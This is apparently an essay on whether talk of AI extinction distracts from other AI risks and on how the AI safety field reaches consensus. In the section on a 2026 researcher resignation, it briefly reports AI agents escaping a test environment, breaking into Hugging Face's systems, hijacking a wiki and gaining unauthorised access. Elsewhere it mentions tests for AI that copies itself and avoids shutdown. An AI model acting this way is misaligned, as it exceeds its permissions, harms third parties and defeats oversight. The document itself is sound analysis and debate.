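Price's argument is a good reply to the editors' dismissal of extinction, but a weaker one to the distraction hypothesis, since a risk can deserve attention and still take it from something else. His rule also applies to catastrophes other than takeover. Gradual disempowerment and a collapse from accumulated harms would be on a similar scale, so the bar for taking them seriously should be almost as low. Price criticises a *Washington Post* article for quoting people who accused the field of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others", but by his own rule such an obsession would be a serious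 fault if the accusation were true.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether fear of extinction takes attention from other risks. The two political scientists preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

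Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with a few opening lines, all on one subject: existential risks from AI, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

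- *Capability*: how likely AI is to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it.
- *Likelihood*: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- *Impact*: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability. They then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about each separately. In Study 3, in June, they asked another 4,800 Americans about capability, likelihood and impact.

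The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the scale. The last column is based on p-values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted upwards to allow for the number of tests. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if headlines had no effect, three or four would still pass the usual test of significance (a p-value below 0.05) by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
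|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
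| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the other seven effects are also positive, though mostly too small to distinguish from zero. All seven should be negative if the headlines also distracted people from present harms.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which is the largest effect in the table and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Taken alone, that result could reasonably suggest that reading about extinction makes biased algorithms seem less serious by comparison. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants, and that is a good reason to doubt it. But Study 3 wasn't an exact repetition. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants in Study 2 also rated one statement about each kind of outcome, whereas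 those in Study 3 rated them all. A small effect remains possible, perhaps limited to some people or some ways of asking.

In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the two kinds of harm as roughly equal in impact, which is odd if they took "existential" to mean the end of humanity. Perhaps they didn't take it literally, or perhaps the ten-point scale had too little room to rate extinction above other harms they considered very bad.

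The experiments show less than the paper's title suggests. Participants saw one set of headlines once, in 2024, while critics worry about years of repetition. The control group read nothing, but a newspaper that drops a story about extinction will print another in its place, possibly about surveillance. The ratings measure opinion, so they can't show how editors, funders or legislators behave. The experiments also compared existential risk with present harms, leaving out slower long-term paths.

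Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, considered the result close to definitive. He also thinks it is unsurprising, because learning a new reason to fear something rarely makes the old reasons less frightening. On this view, more worry about one AI risk usually brings more worry about others. He allows for exceptions, especially in politics, where opponents may attack the weakest item on a list and ignore the rest. He also reads the experiments as clear evidence that the existential headlines raised concern about present harms. Study 1 supports that, but Study 3 gives it very little support.

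One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested that the result may hold only for people with a superficial interest in the subject, since people firmly in one camp often dismiss the other camp's concerns. If so, it may not apply to lawmakers and grantmakers, whose interest is seldom casual.

### When people have to choose between messages

Participants in these experiments could give every risk ten out of ten, but people can't give every risk their full attention, so it is useful to know what they do when they have to choose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person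 saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and the least compelling in each set.

Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children also did well and were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, they did worst in every demographic group, but the detailed results show them fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues campaign for stronger regulation of AI and believe that extinction is a real danger. They say early warnings of mortal danger prompted them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that such warnings fail to move most people. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

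They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the famous 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. If that is right, the general public paid too little attention to extinction for it to crowd out other concerns, and a present harm did more to raise interest in regulation.

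The test shows which messages people prefer, not how hearing one affects their interest in another, so it does not directly measure crowding out. The explanation given for the weakness of extinction messages also looks less secure now, because less than a year later a message about extinction reached more people than any earlier warning of its kind.

### Laws, searches and grants

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for signs that concern about extinction was crowding out other AI risks among institutions. He acknowledges that his work is closer to that of people who worry about extinction, and he calls each kind of evidence weak on its own.

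In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that talk of hypothetical harms shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". At the end of that month, after six months with more extinction warnings than any earlier half-year, President Biden issued an executive order on AI. It covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference.

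The international AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work, but a summit has a limited number of sessions, and those given to existential risk left fewer for other risks.

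Grunewald then used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), interest in copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3. The largest increase, 0.4, was for Emily Bender, one of the best-known critics of extinction talk. She may have gained an audience from that talk, perhaps because journalists wanted someone who disagreed with it.

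Searches for "AI ethics" fell slightly, by about 0.1. Grunewald mentions only copyright as a topic that may have lost attention, but his range for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero. The calculation assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is certainly false, as he acknowledges. A lawsuit or a new product could easily have changed some of these figures.

His evidence on money comes from two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, that support work on present harms.

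| Recipient | Grants made in 2021 | Grants made in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford $0.57m | Ford $1.33m, MacArthur $0.50m |
| AI for the People | Ford $0.30m, MacArthur $0.20m | MacArthur $0.35m |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Ford $1.00m, MacArthur $1.00m | Ford $1.10m |
| **Total** | **$3.07m** | **$3.28m** |

The total rose slightly, and several of the 2023 grants cover fewer years, so the yearly amounts rose more. But the gain went mostly to one organisation, and the Distributed AI Research Institute received less new money than in 2021. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies also announced they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. None of this looks like a collapse in funding. Foundations can take many months to change their priorities, though, so a check in the same year could have missed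 a slower decline. It also can't show how much these organisations would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the two computer scientists behind the normal technology view, once believed the distraction hypothesis. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought distraction had occurred neither in individual opinion, which they had studied, nor among the coalitions that lobby for policy. He also thought campaigners for AI safety and campaigners for AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since the executive order, even though they did not want to cooperate.

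### The Coxon resignation

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and one by a member of Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about a million in its first two days.

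Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this and similar intrusions deserved more attention than Coxon's prediction but got orders of magnitude less. They think the reporters' choice was understandable, because hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, while extinction frightens everyone. They also think people in AI safety were frustrated by the lack of interest in the intrusions, and so were eager to talk to the press as soon as something newsworthy happened.

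The gap in attention was probably very large, though Narayanan and Kapoor give no count of news stories to support "orders of magnitude". Lichtenberg's figures compare resignations with other resignations, and views on X are not the same as newspaper coverage. But even a very large gap doesn't show that Coxon's post took attention away from the intrusions, because by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account the intrusions had little attention to lose.

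Coverage of the resignation brought renewed attention to the intrusions. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* recounts the Hugging Face attack and adds a newer report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that anyone can edit. Mint's article mentions that both companies' models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon calls such events "warning shots" and says that current models pose no risk of extinction. At least some readers must have first heard of the intrusions through the news about extinction.

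Even if fear of extinction leads people to hear much more about an incident, they could still learn the wrong lesson from it. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* complains that people saw malign intelligences in the Hugging Face attack when they should have seen terrible computer security. If that is right, the fear drew attention to the intrusions but away from the cheapest remedy, which is to secure the computers. A survey could test this by asking people who followed the story what they think companies should do next.

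Present concerns may also have helped the warning to spread. According to Lichtenberg, opinion on the data centres that run AI shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. There was no such anger when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Coxon's post reached people who already disliked the industry because of their electricity bills. This explanation fits the timing, but so do others, including the luck of which accounts shared the post first. If it is right, a present harm drew attention to a distant one, which is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis describes.

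### Concern and salience

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue, and salience, which is how high they rank it against other issues. Concern about AI is high, but its salience is very low. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or the advance of computers and technology as the country's most important problem. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of those people are thinking of something like a local data centre.

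Concern about present harms has stayed strong through several years of extinction warnings:

- Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten Americans oppose the building of an AI data centre near them, including 48% of all Americans who strongly oppose it.
- Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, finds that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.
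- In Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same of protecting workers.

The last of these polls appeared a month after Coxon's post, when extinction had been in the news more than ever. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the reporters said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *Terminator*. People seem able to hold both fears at once. The polls show that people do care about lost jobs and wasted resources, although TechCentral.ie's columnist writes that nobody really does. They can't show whether people would care even more if they had never heard of the takeover scenario.

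But these polls, like the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, mostly measure concern. The distraction hypothesis is at least as much about salience, because a legislator can ignore a worry that voters mention only when a pollster raises it. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that when the public ranks an issue low, lobbyists and officials largely decide the outcome.

AI's salience among voters is only half a percent, so concern about one AI risk can take very little attention from the others. AI competes for attention mainly with subjects like the economy and war, and a campaign that raised its salience, even by frightening people about extinction, could bring more attention to every AI risk. Half a percent may also be an underestimate. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI below unemployment and mental health as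 a problem, but someone who fears that AI will take her job may well answer "unemployment".

A serious risk can also be neglected when no other risk competes with it for attention. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report which warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments did not spend that money, and even after Covid-19 they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Voters tend to reward spending on relief more than spending on prevention. If AI's less dramatic dangers get too little attention, this preference may be a large part of the reason, and it would remain even if people stopped talking about extinction.

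Fear of extinction is more likely to crowd out attention to other risks where the total amount of attention is fixed, such as in a summit's agenda, a committee's hearings or a foundation's yearly budget. The evidence from such settings consists of one executive order, one summit and a handful of grants, all from 2023.

### Testing the long-term paths against each other

Goertzel and Drexler mainly object that takeover scenarios draw attention away from other futures, and evidence about present harms is a poor guide to whether that happens. Hoes and Gilardi found statistically that people treat existential and immediate risks as two distinct subjects. Takeover and gradual disempowerment, however, are closer to rival answers to one question, how humanity might lose control to AI. A journalist planning one article on that question, or a donor who wants to prevent that loss of control, has more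 reason to pick one and drop the other.

The remedies can conflict too. Mowshowitz doubts that fear of extinction distracts from present harms, but he thinks people do fixate on one existential risk and then support measures that make another more likely. People who fear only concentrated power may want everyone to have the most capable AI, which would be dangerous if nobody knows how to align it. If they fear only AI takeover, they may instead want the most capable AI confined to a few closely guarded laboratories, which would help a person planning a coup.

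An experiment on readers could measure this competition. Researchers would send people a weekly newsletter for two months, randomly assigning each person a version covering takeover, gradual disempowerment, both, or technology news that mentions neither. Afterwards they would ask everyone to list, without prompts, the ways AI could go badly over the next 50 years, and give each person $100 to divide among groups working on the different paths and a charity unrelated to AI. The charity is needed to show where any extra money for preventing takeover came from. If readers of the takeover newsletter took it from the charity, takeover would have crowded out an unrelated cause rather than other AI futures. If they took it from work on gradual disempowerment, the result would support Goertzel and Drexler's argument.

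Institutions are harder to study, but Coxon's resignation offers an opportunity, because no editor or funder chose its date. Comparing how a fixed pool of money was spent before and after it would be better than counting news stories, since the slow paths probably get so little coverage that a fall would be hard to detect. A grant-maker that judged one round of proposals shortly before September 2026 and another shortly after could have new reviewers score them all for quality, without knowing which round each came from. If, among equally good proposals, those on slow paths were less likely to be funded in the later round and those on takeover were more likely, that would be good evidence of crowding out. The grant-maker would already have most of the records it needs.

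## How a research community settles on one account

Many grant-makers, reviewers and researchers in AI safety read the same forums and know one another, so they do not judge ideas independently, and one person's opinion can easily spread to the others. Drexler thinks the field mistook one possibility for an inevitability, which would mean that many intelligent people made the same mistake. Economists and philosophers have worked out several ways this can happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest.

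### When copying makes sense

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so agreement grows without new information. The economist Abhijit Banerjee described the process in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose researchers decide, one after another, whether takeover or gradual disempowerment is the greater danger. At the start, the two answers are equally likely to be right. Each researcher has some private evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can also see what earlier researchers chose, but not why.

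| Researcher | Own evidence points to | Chooses | What later researchers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takeover | takeover | her evidence |
| 2 | takeover | takeover | his evidence |
| 3 | gradual disempowerment | takeover | nothing |
| 4 | gradual disempowerment | takeover | nothing |

The first researcher can only follow her own evidence. The second can infer her evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and in this version of the model he follows his own.

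The third researcher's evidence points to gradual disempowerment, but she can infer two pieces of evidence for takeover. With two pieces against one, there is a 70% chance that takeover is right, so she should choose it. She would have chosen it whatever her own evidence was, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and copies too, as does everyone after him. All four of these researchers choose takeover even though their evidence is evenly split.

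The first two researchers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They therefore agree 58% of the time, and about 16% of those agreements are wrong (0.09 / 0.58). That figure stays the same however many more researchers join in. If 101 researchers instead pooled their private evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. Cascades also start quickly. When the first two researchers disagree, the third starts afresh, but the chance that no cascade has begun after ten researchers is only about 1%.

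Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997 by having students guess which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from. But people copy less than the model predicts. Georg Weizsäcker analysed 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that participants stuck with their own evidence too often.

The model fits AI safety only in part, because the researchers in it see each other's choices but not the reasons for them. People in AI safety publish their reasons at length. A reader of Carlsmith's report can check each premise instead of guessing what he knew. Copying is more likely in decisions that people seldom explain fully, such as which career to choose or which organisation to fund. It can also affect arguments, for example if a hundred essays rely on Bostrom's book and a reader counts them as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

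### Repetition and reputation

In an availability cascade, a belief seems more plausible because people often repeat it, and people repeat it because it seems plausible. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea in a 1999 article on how governments regulate risk. They combined the information cascade with availability, the rule of thumb that makes murders seem more common than suicides. They also included the effect of reputation, which leads people to repeat a belief, or keep quiet about their doubts, to stay on good terms with everyone else.

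One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside a chemical dump. They thought public alarm there in the late 1970s went far beyond the evidence of harm. They also stressed the role of activists who deliberately start such cascades. They did not think the results were always bad, since a cascade can also draw attention to a danger people had wrongly ignored.

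Reputation makes this kind of cascade harder to break. Someone who has only copied others' view should change her mind when she sees good evidence against it, but someone protecting her reputation may accept the evidence privately and still say nothing. An anonymous survey would reveal her change of mind, but a count of published opinions would not.

### Losing a good idea by sharing results

In computer models from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied groups of scientists who are all honest and share all their evidence. The scientists choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses the method she currently thinks is better, sees how often it works, and tells the colleagues she is connected to. Everyone then updates their beliefs and chooses again.

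The better method may have an unlucky run at the start. If all the scientists are connected, they all hear about it and may all switch to the worse method. They then collect no more results on the better one, so they never find out that the early results were misleading. If each scientist hears only from two neighbours, somebody probably misses the bad news, keeps using the better method and eventually persuades the others. Sparsely connected groups therefore took longer to agree but more often agreed on the right answer.

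Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected long before the 1950s that bacteria caused them, but a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

In the 2010 models, stubborn scientists could also protect a group from early agreement, because they kept testing a method that everyone else had abandoned. By that reasoning, AI safety may benefit from both Yudkowsky and Drexler, even if one of them is badly wrong.

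Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model in 2017 and found that dense connections did harm only when the problem was hard because there were few scientists, few results or only a tiny difference between the methods. AI safety was arguably like that for its first 15 years, when a small number of people had almost no systems to experiment on. But the comparison with the model is also weakest for that period, because those people exchanged arguments, and anyone can still read an argument, such as Drexler's case for AI services, after people stop working on it.

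### A charge of cascade in 2017

Kyle Bogosian applied the idea of an availability cascade to AI safety in 2017, in *Utopia in the Fog*. He posted it as "kbog" on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He thought people had given too much attention to a single superintelligence that controls the world, and too little to futures with many powerful agents.

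Bogosian thought a single dominant superintelligence was plausible but said that hardly anyone had argued for treating it as the default. He pointed to economic research showing that new discoveries become steadily more expensive, which suggests that no single system would get far ahead. He reasoned that if one agent couldn't get superintelligence quickly enough to outcompete everyone else, neither could a group of three or four, so superintelligence would either spread widely or not arrive at all. He also described dangers that could arise without a single ruler, including arms races and evolution that favours whatever copies itself best, conscious or not.

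His evidence of neglect was thin. He could name only three people who had researched such futures. He also noted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had 319 reviews on Amazon, while *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy of copied human minds, had 30. He said the two books came out at a similar time, but Bostrom's had been on sale for about two years longer. Even a fair comparison would show only that one book was more popular, not that people believed its argument because others did.

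Paul Christiano wrote in the long first comment that he did not think a single superintelligence was likely either, and that by default he expected "a world full of many superintelligent systems". He thought this changed little, because whoever uses an AI system wants it to do what they intend, whether it rules the world or competes with a million others. He added that competition is a standard reason to work on alignment, since without competition people could take their time. The main difference he saw was that, in a competitive world, an aligned system must work almost as well as an unaligned one, or people will choose the unaligned one.

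Bogosian replied that without a single dominant system, developers would not need to get the design right the first time. They could build many systems, watch how they behave and remove the bad ones, which would make much of MIRI's early research unnecessary. He also argued that well-aligned agents can still fight, as human factions with good intentions do when each fears the other.

Christiano had the better argument about alignment, though Bogosian was stronger on what it leaves out. One of the field's best-known researchers had already rejected the belief that was supposedly spreading unchecked in a cascade, so it is hard to maintain that everybody had simply absorbed the story. The story may still have attracted people to the field, and they may have kept working on the same problems after they stopped believing it.

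Bogosian also predicted that the neglect would continue, because a single superintelligence is "highly available and catchy". That forecast has held up poorly. Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) considers general AI in the form of a group of systems. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI technology causes human extinction but no single human or machine is responsible. By 2025 the subject had its own foundation and a report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues), with Kulveit and Kasirzadeh among its 44 authors. If a cascade had really closed off the alternatives, this should not have happened within eight years.

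### Funders, forums and deference

The fullest academic study of how the field forms its beliefs is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. They use the concept of an epistemic culture, which the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed to describe the everyday practices through which a group of experts decides what it knows. Their method is qualitative. They trace how three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) brought several communities together, and then examine four ways in which the resulting community develops its ideas and passes them on:

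- career advice and web forums
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

Career advice, forums, papers and competitions could reinforce one another. A student might read career advice that puts AI risk first, join a forum where other readers of that advice discuss forecasts, write a paper that cites the forum, and enter a competition whose judges wrote some of the forecasts. She could come to share the community's view without anyone lying to her or stopping her from reading critics.

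Ahmed and colleagues set out to give a "rich analytical description" of this one community and do not examine parallel ones in depth, which limits what their study can show about narrowing. Most academic fields have their own career ladders, favourite journals and prizes, so without a comparison nobody can tell whether AI safety is more closed than, say, research on AI's present harms. The summary of a podcast interview, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, goes further and describes the community as sustained by a "spiral of reproduced urgency".

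Urgency affects how people check one another's work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, on colleagues who expect AGI within two years and feel they "can’t be standing around writing". Many skip peer review and publish on LessWrong, a web forum, or on the more selective Alignment Forum, where working on alignment professionally is not enough for membership, which requires "significant trust" from existing members. This haste is reasonable if AGI really is two years away, but it leaves the people who most need outside criticism with little time for it.

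Funding is concentrated too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, and a small circle of like-minded donors pays for much of new researchers' training. Many funders and researchers also live and work near one another in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and some are married to each other. Zollman's model gives a reason to worry about such a close network. *Gradual Disempowerment*'s lead author, Jan Kulveit, works in Prague, which may be relevant, though one case is very weak evidence.

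Transformer gives one example of a fashion. Many young researchers took up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand AI models by examining their inner workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its work in the area, so the fashion was at least reversible. The example also concerns a research method, which people with very different expectations about AI could find useful.

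Nobody has shown that funders punish disagreement, and there is some evidence against it. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published this criticism of its own circle. In 2023, when it was called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI risk. Quintin Pope won one of the top prizes for an attack on the "sharp left turn", the sudden change that Soares relies on. Still, a researcher considering three years' work on an unfashionable subject may guess that nobody will fund it and never apply, which would leave no record of rejection.

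Deference is easier to observe because people sometimes admit to it. In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, Ngo says that Open Philanthropy was investigating AI timelines so thoroughly that he was "happy to defer to them". This is a sensible division of labour, and the harm comes mostly from people who defer without saying so. Because Ngo discloses his deference, a careful reader won't count his timeline as a second opinion.

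Euan McLean tried to get around this problem in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). He interviewed 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked them to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others. When he asked what mistakes the community had made, their answers included insularity and too little independent thought. The people who made these criticisms clearly don't all have the same faults, though they may notice them more easily in their colleagues than in themselves.

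### The reasons changed

The case for worrying about AI changed considerably around 2018 and 2019. Bostrom's 2014 book had focused on takeover by a single, rapidly improving system. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued that people had committed themselves to AI risk because of arguments that nobody had examined closely enough. In January 2019, Ngo distinguished six arguments for the importance of AI safety. Some of them don't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and one concerns misuse by humans. Tom Adamczewski published a history of the shift the same year.

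Christiano's March 2019 essay *What failure looks like* offered a new picture of the catastrophe. In its first half, society uses AI to pursue what is easy to measure, such as profits or lower reported crime, until people can no longer steer towards what they actually want. This is close to gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues named six years later.

*Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Vinding, 2018) questioned the field's priorities more broadly. It called most talk of superintelligence conceptually confused and asked whether altruists had thought hard enough about what else they could do with their time. AI Impacts' *The tyranny of the god scenario* is a personal account of why it is intuitively appealing to imagine one all-powerful AI. Its author began to question the idea when he saw that Elon Musk and OpenAI were pursuing plans that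 didn't fit it, and he had to either dismiss them or think harder about other scenarios. He suspected that many people in AI safety had felt the same appeal, but said he had no basis for concluding that it had led them to make bad decisions.

This history can support either side. A critic would find it suspicious that the reasons changed while the conclusion, that AI might well destroy humanity, did not. People who have built careers on a conclusion have a motive to find new reasons for it. Collier makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's changing reasons for expecting AI to have alien aims.

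But scientists often reach a true conclusion through a bad argument and then find better ones. A field that was only repeating itself would not have produced Garfinkel's talk or Ngo's list. A fairer test is whether anyone's confidence fell when an argument failed. Someone who gave takeover a 50% chance because they expected a sudden jump, and who then stops expecting it, should lower that figure unless the new arguments are just as strong and do not share the old one's assumptions. Hardly anyone recorded their estimates before and after 2018, so this is hard to check.

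Prominent members disagree in public. Carlsmith and Soares start from the same premises, but their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe differ more than tenfold. In 2022, Christiano answered Yudkowsky's case for near-certain ruin with a long list of points on which he thought Yudkowsky was wrong. These disagreements are strong evidence against a cascade in beliefs about how likely the catastrophe is. They are weaker evidence against Drexler's complaint, because two people can argue for years over whether a machine will seize power without asking whether anyone needs to build that sort of machine.

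### Twenty-two forecasters

If people hold a belief mainly because those around them do, long and serious discussion with well-informed people who disagree should weaken it. The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to this experiment in its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap.

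*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, while most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, debated online and talked by video. The sceptics spent about 80 hours each on the project, and the concerned participants about 31.

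| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Neither side moved much towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews pointed out that the project gave each side a lot of the other's material, so the sceptics and the concerned cannot have been disagreeing just because they had read different things.

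The two groups hardly disagreed about how capable AI would become, and they did not expect events in the next few years to settle their dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues asked which question, answered by 2030, would bring the groups closest to agreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to a leading question like this to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20.

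Most of the gap came from beliefs about the longer run and from general outlook. The concerned participants tended to think that machines cleverer than people would be so new that history offers little guidance. The sceptics thought such an extreme prediction needed very strong evidence, and they expected change to be slower and people to adapt. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, likewise traces the dispute over existential risk to different assumptions about cause and effect in complex systems, and finds little disagreement about moral values.

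80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years, where catastrophe means extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Although the sceptics had rejected a sudden end this century, many still took seriously a slow decline in which AI plays a part. This suggests that people who dismiss the takeover scenario could be a natural audience for work on slower paths to catastrophe.

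None of this looks like an information cascade, because in the model a modest amount of public evidence can reverse a cascade, and eight weeks of it barely changed the participants' views. Nor does it look like a field following the evidence, since both groups had the evidence and still did not converge. The institute chose people who disagreed, so they were probably more settled in their views than most, and 22 participants are too few to represent anyone else. They also finished in May 2023, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own.

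Selection is a simpler explanation of the agreement within AI safety. If people with a certain outlook find the arguments convincing and join, most of the field will agree even if nobody ever copied anyone. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and it now rejects nearly as large a share of its applicants as Harvard does. MATS could distinguish selection from copying by asking every applicant to estimate privately how likely AI takeover and several other paths are, then asking again a year later. Selection would produce a difference between the estimates of accepted and rejected applicants. If the accepted applicants' estimates grew more alike during the year, and they could not name any new evidence that had changed their minds, that would indicate copying.

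### Signs of copying and signs of persuasion

Agreement looks the same whether people copied one another or found the evidence persuasive, but other signs should differ.

| What to look at | If people mostly copied | If the evidence persuaded them |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimates made before any discussion | widely spread, then closer after people talk | already fairly close |
| Anonymous answers compared with public ones | more doubt in the anonymous answers | little difference |
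| Where people's reasons come from | the same few essays | several separate kinds of evidence |
| A central argument fails | confidence hardly changes | confidence falls, unless other evidence replaces the argument |
| Informed outsiders study the question | they mostly keep their own views | they move towards the field's view |

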